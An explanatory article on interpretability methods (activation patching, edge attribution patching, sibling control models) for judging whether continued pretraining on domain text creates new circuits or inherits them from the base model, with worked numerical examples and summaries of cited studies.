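# Does continued pretraining create new circuits? Comparing a domain-adapted language model with its base model

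## Continued pretraining, circuits and detectors

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To make a model for medicine, law or programming, developers usually take a general-purpose model, called the base model, and train it further on text from that field. This further training is called continued pretraining, and it produces the adapted model.

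Researchers who look inside an adapted model often find parts that seem specific to the domain, such as a neuron that activates on drug names. Continued pretraining may not have created these parts, because the training text of general-purpose models already contains a good deal of medicine, law and code. The neuron may already have been in the base model, with the same function or a different one. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a few ideas about how these networks compute.

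### Components and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vector through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block consists of several heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. The MLP block works on one position at a time and consists of many neurons, each of which computes a single number, its activation. A "component" can be a head, an MLP block or a single neuron.

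*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream, the vector that runs through all the layers, as a shared channel. Each block "reads" from the stream by taking a linear projection of it and "writes" to it by adding its own output. At any depth, the stream is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits to probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can calculate each component's direct contribution to a logit separately, if they set aside a normalisation step that rescales the total.

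The additive structure also connects every pair of layers, however far apart they are. Elhage and colleagues call the strength of this connection a virtual weight, which is the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights. Training can therefore change a neuron's effect on later layers without changing the neuron itself.

### Circuits and detectors

A circuit is a small set of components, with the connections between them, that reproduces the model's behaviour on some task. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an invented example, much tidier than real circuits, in which two components complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies the embedding of "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of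 "Prize".

The neuron in this example is a detector, meaning that it responds to a particular property of the input and affects the output through that response. A neuron that activates on drug names but changes nothing downstream is only a correlate of drug names. Researchers cannot tell the two apart by recording activations alone. They have to intervene on the neuron's activity to test whether it affects the output.

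### Activation patching, with numbers

The usual intervention is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. For example, the clean prompt could be "Metformin is used to treat", with the answer "diabetes", and the corrupted prompt "Amoxicillin is used to treat", with the answer "infection". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the corrupted prompt, and then runs it on the corrupted prompt again with one neuron's activation replaced by its saved clean value.

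To score the runs, one takes the logit difference, here the logit of "diabetes" minus the logit of "infection". Suppose (the figures are invented) that it is 4.0 in the clean run, −2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda divide the change that the patch produced by the whole gap between the clean and corrupted runs:

$$\frac{2.5-(-2.0)}{4.0-(-2.0)} = \frac{4.5}{6.0} = 0.75$$

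Patching this one neuron closes three quarters of the gap. A value of 0 would mean the patch had no effect, and 1 would mean it fully restored the clean behaviour.

The reverse test puts the neuron's corrupted activation into the clean run. If the logit difference falls only from 4.0 to 3.0, the neuron is hardly necessary for the behaviour, even though it is sufficient for most of it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that sufficiency and necessity are separate questions. A known cause of this pattern is the backup heads in some models, which do little in an ordinary run but take over when a researcher disables the head that normally performs the task.

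A component can be part of a circuit even if patching it does not change the output. In the Nobel circuit, the head is part of the circuit, but restoring it alone does nothing because the neuron also depends on the embedding of "Peace", which is still corrupted. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these techniques for non-experts, therefore goes too far when it says that an unchanged output means the relevant information lay elsewhere. A positive result also does not show that the patched component computed the property itself, since its clean activation already carries whatever earlier components computed.

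The choice of prompts matters as much, because patching traces only the difference between them. Comparing a prompt that mentions metformin with one that mentions amoxicillin can reveal a component that separates diabetes drugs from antibiotics. It would miss a component that responds to drug names in general, because that component would behave identically on both prompts. Evidence for a "medical detector" therefore applies only to the contrast tested.

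### What continued pretraining is

In continued pretraining the developer starts from the base model's weights and minimises the ordinary pretraining loss on new, unlabelled text. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i}\sum_{k} \log p_\theta\left(x^{(i)}_k \mid x^{(i)}_{<k}\right)$$

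where θ stands for the model's weights, $x^{(i)}_k$ is the k-th token of document i, and $x^{(i)}_{<k}$ is everything before it. The loss is large when the model gives low probability to the token that in fact came next. Every token in the document counts.

Instruction fine-tuning uses a similar formula, but the data are pairs of a question and an answer. In the version that Chen and colleagues give, the sum runs over only the tokens of the answer. The question serves as context, and the model isn't trained to predict it.

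Low-rank adapters (LoRA) restrict how the weights can change, and a developer can use them with either loss. Training keeps the original weight matrix W frozen and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The model's behaviour can still change, because W + BA can respond to inputs that W alone did not.

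Training from scratch on domain text begins from random weights, so no detector can come from a base model. *Domain-Adaptive Continued Pre-Training of Small Language Models* (Faroz, 2025) describes one financial model trained from scratch and another made by continued pretraining. BloombergGPT, which has 50 billion parameters, was trained from scratch on about 708 billion tokens, roughly half of them financial. FinPythia was made by training an existing model, Pythia-6.9B, on about 24 billion financial tokens, about 8% of the number used in Pythia's original training.

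The standard reference for the method is Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, who called it domain-adaptive pretraining. Others had tried it on single domains; Gururangan and colleagues tested four, with one model. They took RoBERTa, a general English model trained on over 160 GB of text, and gave it a single further pass over each of four corpora of 2 to 8 billion tokens. Loss on held-out documents fell from 1.32 to 0.99 for biomedical papers, from 1.63 to 1.34 for computer science papers and from 2.10 to 1.93 for Amazon reviews. For news, which RoBERTa's original corpus already covered, it rose slightly, from 1.08 to 1.16. (RoBERTa learns to fill in masked words rather than to predict the next one, so these losses are not the quantity in the formula above.)

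"Don't Stop Pretraining" also tested whether continued pretraining on unrelated text helped as much. In classifying relations between chemicals and proteins, plain RoBERTa scored 81.9, the version adapted to biomedical text 84.2, and a version adapted to Amazon reviews 79.4. In classifying why one paper cites another, plain RoBERTa scored 63.0, the version adapted to computer science text 75.4, and a version adapted to news 66.4. Some of the gain on the citation task therefore seems to come from more training of any kind, so studies of a model's internals also need control models trained further on unrelated text.

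Continued pretraining has since been done on a much larger scale. *Intern-S1-Pro* (Intern-S1-Pro Team, 2026) reports continued pretraining of a trillion-parameter scientific model on 6 trillion tokens of text and image-text data, roughly 800 times the size of the 2020 biomedical corpus. The team also enlarged the network by adding "experts", the alternative MLP blocks to which such a model routes each token, so its components no longer correspond one to one with those of its parent. A clean comparison requires a matched pair, meaning a base and an adapted model with the same architecture, tokenizer and ancestry.

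Released domain models are often the product of several kinds of training. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, started from instruction-tuned models, trained them for two epochs on 5.1 billion words of German medical text, and then merged each result with its starting checkpoint. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's coding model Composer 2 went through continued pretraining on mostly code, a short phase of fine-tuning, and then large-scale reinforcement learning. Domain text may also be a minority of the corpus. *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) describes a Chinese legal model trained on 20% legal and 80% general text to preserve general abilities. A detector in the final checkpoint of any of these models could therefore come from something other than domain text.

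### Five things that further training can do to a detector

Suppose a researcher finds a neuron in an adapted medical model that responds to the names of diabetes drugs and raises the logit of "diabetes". If continued pretraining left this neuron unchanged, the neuron at the same position in the base model will respond to the same names, and patching it will shift the logit difference by the same amount, within measurement error. The adapted model's improvement at medicine must then come from changes elsewhere.

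Training could also have amplified a neuron the base model already had. In that case, the neuron responds to the same inputs and pushes the output in the same direction in both models, but it pushes more strongly in the adapted model, either because its activation is larger or because each unit of activation has more effect. Its selectivity should not change, so if the neuron used to respond to all hormones and now responds only to diabetes drugs, training did more than amplify it.

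If training changed how the neuron's output is used, the neuron already separates metformin from amoxicillin in the base model, but patching it there hardly changes the model's preference between "diabetes" and "infection". The components that receive its output use it for something else, perhaps to predict that a dose will follow. In the adapted model, the same response affects the prediction of the disease name. Path patching, a variant that alters what one chosen component receives from another and leaves every other connection alone, should find this link in the adapted model but not in the base model. Training could also have changed the neuron's input connections. In that case, the neuron already promoted "diabetes" in the base model, but different inputs now activate it.

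A dormant detector is harder to recognise. The base model has weights that could act as the detector, but they contribute nothing on ordinary prompts, either because an input they need is missing or because another component does the job first. Recordings and simple patches in the base model therefore give the same results as if there were no detector. If the researcher supplies the missing input or disables the other component, the neuron responds and changes the output. In the adapted model, it does this without intervention. Backup heads show that trained models contain such components, but not that continued pretraining brings them into regular use.

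Finally, the detector may have been absent from the base model and built by continued pretraining. The neuron exists in the base model, since the architecture is the same, but it does something unrelated, and no other component or combination of components does the detector's job. No intervention on the base model's activations should make its existing weights separate the drug names and pass the result to the output. This is the hardest of the five claims to establish because it is negative, and the base model might hold the same detector at another position or spread over many neurons as a feature (a direction in activation space that represents the property).

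The neuron from the patching example illustrates the contrast, again with invented figures. We assume it affects the logits only directly, so its patching effect is its response (how much more active it is on metformin than on amoxicillin) times the effect of each unit of response.

| Model | Response, ordinary run | Response, missing input supplied | Effect per unit | Patching effect, ordinary run |
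|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model, in all five cases | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Base model, if training left it unchanged | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Base model, if training amplified it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Base model, if training connected it differently | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Base model, if it was dormant | 0.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Base model, if it was absent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

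The adapted model has one row because all five histories can end in the same weights. Any experiment on the adapted model alone depends only on those weights and the prompts, so it gives the same result whichever history is true, even with more prompts or finer patching. The histories differ in the base model, but an ordinary patch there still gives zero for three of the five.

The fact that the detector looks medical also doesn't show that continued pretraining created it. The Composer 2 team notes that the base models it started from had already trained on large amounts of code, so a detector for some property of code could well have formed during that earlier training. Real cases will also be less clear-cut than those in the table. A patching effect of 0.05 in the base model might reflect a weak detector that continued pretraining could amplify, or it might be noise. Parts of the same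 circuit can also have different origins. In a medical counterpart of the Nobel circuit, the head that copies the previous word forward could be inherited unchanged while the neuron that reads the result is new, so each component and each connection has to be checked separately.

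## What the base model can show, and which other models are needed

Researchers who find a drug-name detector in a medical model often confuse three claims about where it came from: that training on medical text created it, that the adapted model inherited it from the base model's weights, and that models of this architecture develop such a detector however they are trained.

The base model is enough to refute the claim that medical training created a drug-name detector. If the neuron at the same position in the base model already responds to drug names and affects the output through that response, then medical training did not create the detector, and the adapted model probably inherited it. Medical training may still have amplified the detector or connected it to other parts of the network.

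The adapted model started from the base model's weights, so finding the detector in both models counts as a single case and does not show that the detector recurs across the architecture. To show that, researchers need models that started from different random weights.

If the detector is missing from the base model, it formed during continued pretraining, but the cause could have been the extra training rather than the medical text. A base model whose pretraining stopped early might have developed the same detector from another 20 billion tokens of ordinary web pages.

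### The parent and its siblings

The most important comparison model is the exact parent, the checkpoint at which continued pretraining began. A model released as a "base" model may already have had specialized training. The 1B release of the open model OLMo 2, for example, had gone through a late training stage of 50 billion tokens, 10 billion of them mathematics (Borodin, Krylova and colleagues, *Diffract*, 2026). A mathematics detector in that release could have come from that stage, but it would still count as inherited in a model adapted from the release.

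A sibling model controls for the effect of more training. It starts from the same base model as the medical model and trains for the same number of tokens, with the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule, but on general text. If the detector also appears in the sibling, medical text was not necessary for it to form.

Borodin and colleagues trained siblings of this kind from OLMo 2 checkpoints with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They continued training on mathematics, instruction data, code or mostly general web text, for 20 billion tokens in the two smaller sizes and 10 billion in the largest. They measured how far the main directions of each attention head's weight matrix had rotated away from the parent. The heads rotated least in the models trained on general text. Some heads changed substantially with every kind of data, while others changed mainly in one domain. Someone who compared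 only the mathematics model with its parent would have attributed both kinds of change to the mathematics data.

To separate them, the team scored each head h by how much it changed in the domain run relative to the general-text run:

$$s_h = \operatorname{scale}\left(\lVert W_h^{\text{domain}} - W_h^{\text{parent}}\rVert\right) - \operatorname{scale}\left(\lVert W_h^{\text{text}} - W_h^{\text{parent}}\rVert\right)$$

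The double bars denote the size of the weight change, and "scale" rescales the changes within each run to between 0 and 1. If a head's scaled change were 0.9 in the mathematics run and 0.8 in the text run, it would score 0.1. A head with scaled changes of 0.6 and 0.1 would score 0.5, although it changed less in both runs. Because the formula scales each run separately, the score ranks heads but does not compare the absolute amount of change in the two runs.

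Using this ranking, the team reset heads to their parent weights and checked the model's accuracy on school mathematics problems. They could reset up to 60% of the heads without a significant loss of accuracy, and resetting about 15% of them in the 7B model raised accuracy by up to 4%. Most of the changes to heads were therefore unnecessary for the improvement in mathematics. The score is only a way of choosing candidates, since a head's weights can change while its function stays the same. The changes were also spread much more evenly across heads when the 1B parent had seen only 20 billion tokens instead of 4 trillion, so an experiment on a briefly trained model may mislead.

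Continued training on general text sometimes changes a model's circuits very little. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) examined a 124M-parameter model that switched during training from one collection of English web text to another. The paper looked for induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After "A B … A", they attend to B and help to predict it. The same five heads met the threshold for induction heads before and after the switch. But the second phase lasted only about half a billion tokens and the two collections are similar, so this is weak evidence about a run of 20 billion tokens.

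An invented example shows how much the general-text sibling can alter a conclusion. A researcher finds the circuit for a medical task in the parent and in two siblings, and each circuit has 100 connections. The medical sibling's circuit shares 33 connections with the parent's. Without a control, the researcher might attribute the other 67 to medical training. But the general-text sibling's circuit shares only 35 connections with the parent's, so 65 of its connections are also new. The medical sibling has just 2 more new connections than the general-text sibling, or 3% of its 67, so further training produces most of the change even without an emphasis on medicine.

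This subtraction compares only the amount of change. The 67 new connections in one sibling and the 65 in the other could be nearly identical or entirely different. If they largely coincide, further training changed the circuit in much the same way regardless of the text. If they don't, the text may have influenced which connections the model now uses, or the circuit may be unstable and vary between training runs. A second general-text run, with the documents in another order, would help distinguish these explanations. If the two general-text circuits resemble each other no more than they resemble the medical one, the overlap gives no sign of a domain effect. The two extra connections could still include the one that matters, so a small excess does not rule out a new medical detector.

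A sibling trained on another domain helps distinguish circuits that respond to medical content from those that respond to technical style. Medical text is more formal than web text and has more abbreviations, long compound words and citations. Legal text shares some of these properties. If the supposed drug-name detector appears in the medical and legal siblings but not in the general-text one, it probably responds to technical prose. The other domain must differ enough from medicine in subject matter. Chemistry papers would be a poor choice because they also contain drug names.

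### Models with no shared ancestry

If a model trained from scratch on medical text develops a detector with the same function, medical text is enough to produce one without general pretraining. The adapted model's detector may still have come from its base model. If the model trained from scratch doesn't develop a detector, it may have been trained on too little text. Published models rarely allow a fair comparison. BloombergGPT and FinPythia, the financial models mentioned earlier, differ in size and number of training tokens, as well as in whether training started from scratch or from an existing model.

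The obvious way to test whether a detector recurs is to train the same architecture again on the same data with another seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights. The researcher then has to decide what counts as the same detector. Head 3 of layer 5 in an adapted model is the same head as in its parent, with updated weights, but heads can't be matched by number across seeds because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components in two models can correspond: by what they do, when they form in training, where they are in the model, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy. Trott considers only the first strictly necessary for saying that two circuits perform the same function.

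Trott then followed heads that attend to the previous token in four small Pythia models, each trained with nine seeds. Pythia is a family of open language models with saved checkpoints from throughout training. In nearly all of these runs, such heads appeared after roughly 2 billion tokens. The layer where they formed varied much more. In the smallest model, it was usually layer 3 or 4. Trott measured where the heads attend but not how they affect the output, so they are only candidates for a shared mechanism.

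Xu intervened on six copies of a 51M-parameter model that had learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a story. The copies differed only in their random seed. In one copy, a search picked out four heads in the first layer. Disabling them cut accuracy from 0.84 to 0.15, while disabling four other first-layer heads made no difference. In the other five copies, the same search picked out heads in the last three layers. However, disabling the first copy's four positions in a second copy also cut accuracy, from 0.53 to 0.25. Xu concludes that both copies use these heads, but the reported control for the second copy disabled random heads only in the late layers, so general damage to the first layer could explain the drop.

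Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, retrained 26 small architectures from different seeds, most of them 50 times. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, even though choosing the best match raises the average. The residual stream was more stable than the heads, so a medical property might recur across runs as a direction in the stream even if no particular head does. They also warn against using circuits from a single model trained on disease data to explain the disease, because a retrained model might not contain those circuits.

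An untrained model with the same architecture and random weights serves as a check on the search method. Random weights still give different words different vectors, so some neurons will respond more to drug names than to other words by chance. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on trained and random Pythia models. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into a large dictionary of features. In many settings, features from the trained and random models got similar scores for how well an automatic system could explain them. If a search for medical neurons does equally well on random weights, its results are not evidence of learning.

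### From one model family to several

Early evidence on whether circuits recur came from models that differ in size but share almost everything else. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. In indirect object identification, the model is given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should assign "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The other three tasks were choosing a later year, a pronoun of the right gender, and a verb that agrees with its subject. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the full model's performance with at most 5% of the model's connections.

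Models of all sizes acquired the tasks, and the heads that supported them, after similar numbers of tokens. Name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Individual heads then gained and lost roles. In the 160M model, one head became a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took over. The steps of the name task stayed the same throughout. The heads that the team had identified generally accounted for more than half of the relevant effect at each step, and for more than 70% at the last step. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

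Tigges and colleagues concluded that a circuit found in a small model can still be informative about a larger or longer-trained one. Their results also strengthen the case for including a sibling model trained further on general text, because attention heads swapped roles even without a change of domain. But they studied only the Pythia family, whose models share the same training data and setup, and said they could not tell whether the findings apply to other models. They also expected that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions.

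Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, has since compared three model families at about 1 billion active parameters. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different corpora. OLMoE 1B-7B was trained on the same type of corpus as OLMo but routes each token to 8 of 64 experts. There were again four tasks: the name task, the later-year task, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. For each task, Xu selected small groups of heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with an average, and measured the change in accuracy. For the main task-specific groups, Xu also used ten random sets of heads from the same layers as a control.

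On the name task, all three models gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts. The table gives each intact model's accuracy and the change in percentage points after Xu disabled each group. A prompt counts as correct only if the right name was the top prediction. S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name and suppress it.

| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
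|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group of heads matters most in each column. Disabling the S-inhibition heads lowered OLMo's accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 7 for random sets of heads. Disabling the name movers lowered OLMoE's accuracy by 18 points, compared with about half a point for random sets. Accuracy doesn't capture every effect, however. In OLMoE, disabling the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95.

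Results on the later-year task also varied between models. Disabling five task-specific heads lowered Pythia's score by 69 points and OLMo's by less than 1. Xu concludes that no two of the twelve task-model combinations share the same main group of heads with effects of similar size. This is somewhat too strong, because on the task about cities, previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and disabling them lowered scores by 32 and 38 points respectively.

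The 2026 results limit how far anyone can generalise from the Pythia study, but they do not overturn it. Tigges and colleagues compared sizes within one family, and Xu compared families at one size. Their results do seem to conflict on Pythia itself, since Tigges and colleagues found that name movers were central, while Xu found that disabling them helped slightly. Different methods may explain part of this. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the heads' effect on the logits passed through the name movers, whereas Xu disabled the five heads that best fitted the attention pattern, and other heads could have compensated. When Xu disabled the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, Pythia came to prefer the wrong name. Xu also had only one training run per family, so a difference between two families could be due to the seed.

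Simpler components may recur more widely. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu reports that every model tested relied on a small group of induction heads, even these three, which began with scores of only 1 to 5% on that artificial test. A drug-name detector is far more specialised than an induction head, so to claim that it recurs, a researcher would have to search for it separately in each independently trained model and test its effect there.

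### What breaks a match

Even a carefully chosen pair of models can differ in ways unrelated to domain knowledge, and an extended tokenizer is a common example. If the base model splits "metformin" into three tokens and the adapted model has it as one, the base model must combine the pieces before any neuron can respond to the drug, while the adapted model can identify it directly from a new embedding. A neuron that responds to that embedding looks like a new medical detector, but it may only replace the components that combined the pieces. The prompts also have different lengths, so activations no longer line up by position. Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by defining continued pretraining as training that keeps the base model's tokenizer. When tokenizers do differ, researchers can restrict the prompts to words that are one token in every model, as Xu did across the three families,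 though in medicine this would probably exclude most drug names.

If developers start from an instruction-tuned model, as Doll and colleagues did for German medicine, and a researcher compares the result with the original base model, every effect of the instruction tuning will look like an effect of the medical training. For example, a detector for questions that ask for advice would appear in the adapted model but not the base model, even though no medical text produced it. The right comparison is with the instruction-tuned model the developers started from.

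Instruction data in the domain corpus creates the same confusion even when the adapted model is compared with the correct parent. In experiments by Borodin and colleagues, training on instruction data rotated the attention heads further from the parent's than training on general text did. If one fifth of a medical corpus is questions and answers, one fifth of the control corpus should be non-medical questions and answers. Otherwise the two corpora differ in both subject and format.

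The control model also has to be trained with the same objectives as the domain model. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes biomedical models that normally learn by filling in masked words. Switching them to next-token prediction for part of the training, and then back, changed the representations in layers 0 to 7 more than nine times as much as changing the random seed did, even though the architecture stayed the same. If the domain model had such a phase and its control did not, the resulting differences could be mistaken for effects of the biomedical text.

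Merging changes the weights after training has finished, so the comparison requires the checkpoint from before the merge. In the simplest merge, developers average the adapted model with its parent or a sibling. Suppose a neuron activates only when its input exceeds 1.5, and that on drug names this input is 0 in the parent and 2 after medical training. If an equal merge brings the input to 1, the neuron does not activate, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that medical training had built nothing. The merge may not be apparent from the model's behaviour. Borodin and colleagues could blend siblings from different domains in any proportion without a notable loss of quality in either domain, at least when the parent had been through long pretraining.

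The two models may perform different tasks on the same prompt. An instruction-tuned medical model may answer a question that its base model continues with more questions. A detector that raises the logit of "diabetes" then has little effect on the base model's output, even if it is present and intact. It is safer to use plain sentences that both models can complete. The researcher should also check that each model prefers the right answer before comparing circuits. Tigges and colleagues consider circuits generally not meaningful when they come from early checkpoints that perform the task poorly, and the same caution applies to a base model that cannot yet do the medical task.

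## Finding the circuit in each model and measuring the overlap

Researchers must find a circuit in both the base model and the adapted model before they can compare the two. Patching every edge (a connection through which one component's output reaches another's input) separately is slow, because each edge needs its own run on every pair of prompts. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the results at once from gradients, which measure how steeply the model's loss changes when an activation changes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) introduced a more reliable version, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

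### Scoring and selecting edges

Like activation patching, EAP-IG needs a clean and a corrupted prompt, such as the earlier ones about metformin and amoxicillin. The researcher records every component's output on both. The edge from component u to component v then gets the score

$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_v L\left(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\right)$$

The first factor is the difference between u's output on the corrupted prompt, $z'_u$, and on the clean prompt, $z_u$. The second is the gradient of the loss L with respect to v's input, averaged over m blends of the clean prompt's embeddings, e, and the corrupted prompt's, e′. The last blend is the clean prompt. L is usually the negative of the logit difference. Hanna and colleagues use five blends.

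In an invented example, u outputs a single number, 2 on the metformin prompt and 0 on the amoxicillin prompt. The gradients at the five blends are −0.5, −0.8, −0.4, −0.1 and 0, which average −0.36. The score is (0 − 2) × (−0.36) = 0.72, so corrupting this edge should lower the logit difference by about 0.72. Plain EAP would give the edge a score of 0, because it uses only the gradient at the clean prompt, which is 0.

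The researcher ranks the edges by absolute score, so that edges that push the model away from the right answer can be included too. The simplest method is to keep the top n edges. Hanna and colleagues instead build the circuit backwards from the output, at each step adding the highest-ranked edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. They then remove components that have no input or no output in the circuit.

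The last step is the faithfulness check. The model runs on the clean prompt, but every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted activation. If b is the full model's logit difference on the clean prompt, b′ its logit difference on the corrupted prompt, and c the result with only the circuit intact, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{c - b'}{b - b'}$$

With the earlier figures of 4.0 for the clean run and −2.0 for the corrupted run, a circuit that reaches 3.1 has a faithfulness of 5.1/6.0 = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that reached at least 0.85 with 1 to 2% of the edges. Other researchers fix the number of edges in advance and accept whatever faithfulness results.

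### Where the approximation fails

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG circuits for six simple tasks in GPT-2 small with circuits found by actually patching each edge. On subject–verb agreement, plain EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because it missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block. EAP-IG gave that edge a high score. On the name task, however, EAP-IG circuits levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits from actual patching quickly passed 0.8. This gap appeared only when the loss was the logit difference, not when it was KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution moves.

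EAP-IG scores correlate with real patching effects at above 0.8, but they estimate the size of those effects poorly. If an edge scores 0.2 in the base model and 0.6 in the adapted model, training did not necessarily triple its effect. Patching that edge in both models would measure the change directly.

Scoring edges one at a time also has a cost, which real patching shares. If a backup head takes over when an edge fails, corrupting the edge hardly changes the output and the edge gets a low score. An edge that appears only in the adapted model's circuit may therefore have been active in the base model all along, with another edge masking its effect. (Ranking components by their direct contribution to the output is cheaper still, but it misses anything that acts through later layers.)

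### Prompts that one model fails

A base model usually fails more medical prompts than the adapted model. If the researcher gives each model only the prompts it passes, the two circuits may differ because the prompts differ. Using only prompts that both models pass removes this problem, but leaves mostly easy prompts.

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, tried both approaches. They studied whether models predict a person or a thing as the next word. "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, while "The victim was blinded by the" should be followed by an inanimate cause. They generated 20,000 such pairs and kept the 16,305 that another language model rated as plausible. In 9,532 of these, the noun and the verb were each a single token in all four models.

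Each prompt's score was the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of inanimate nouns. A model passed a pair if the score was positive for the first prompt and negative for the second. Guessing would pass 25% of pairs, and the models passed 45 to 50%. There were 3,076 pairs that all four models passed.

The team then ran EAP-IG twice on each model, once with 500 clear-cut pairs from the model's own set and once with 500 from the shared set. Each time, they tested circuits of several sizes and kept the smallest that reached 85% faithfulness on the remaining pairs. The table compares each model's two circuits. The Jaccard similarity is the number of edges the two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

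| Model | Pairs passed | Edges, own prompts | Edges, shared prompts | Edges in both | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4,721 | 1,342 | 1,342 | 1,236 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4,734 | 16,806 | 16,806 | 15,307 | 0.836 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,371 | 4,992 | 4,992 | 4,751 | 0.908 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4,300 | 12,017 | 8,836 | 8,594 | 0.701 |

Qwen's value is lower mostly because its two circuits differ in size. The larger circuit contains 97% of the smaller one, but two circuits of these sizes cannot have a Jaccard similarity above 0.74. The values for the other three models fall within the 0.8 to 1.0 range that Punzo and colleagues found when they changed only the discovery samples. The choice between own and shared prompts therefore made little difference here.

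This is only partly reassuring. The four models were about equally good at the task, so the shared set kept roughly two thirds of each model's prompts. If an adapted model is much better than its base model, the shared set can be small and unrepresentative. Both sets also excluded every prompt that the model failed.

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two 7B models with descendants retrained to fill in masked text instead of predicting the next token. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen2.5 solved 23.6% of the puzzles and its descendant, Dream, solved 47.7%. Both models solved 507 of the 2,500 puzzles, and the team used 500 of these for the circuit search. The comparison therefore left out the puzzles that only Dream could solve, which were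 more than a quarter of the total.

Researchers can use prompts that both models pass to test whether an old mechanism survived. But a new medical detector probably matters most on prompts that only the adapted model passes. Researchers can check whether the adapted model's circuit, found on the shared prompts, is still faithful on these newly solved ones. If it isn't, the newly solved prompts depend on edges that the first search missed.

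Another option is to keep the problems that the model gets wrong, as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) did in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B on five kinds of arithmetic and searched for circuits on held-out problems. Before fine-tuning, the model continued only 15.7% of number sequences correctly, yet a circuit with 5% of its edges reproduced over 80% of its performance. Wang and colleagues conclude that circuits can be faithful whatever the model's accuracy, and report that the pretrained model's circuits changed much less under perturbed prompts than those of a randomly initialised model.

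This does not really conflict with Tigges and colleagues' view that circuits from poorly performing checkpoints are generally not meaningful. Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces its own model's behavior, so a circuit can be faithful even when the model's answers are wrong. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found before fine-tuning describes how the base model processed number sequences, even though the model usually got the number wrong.

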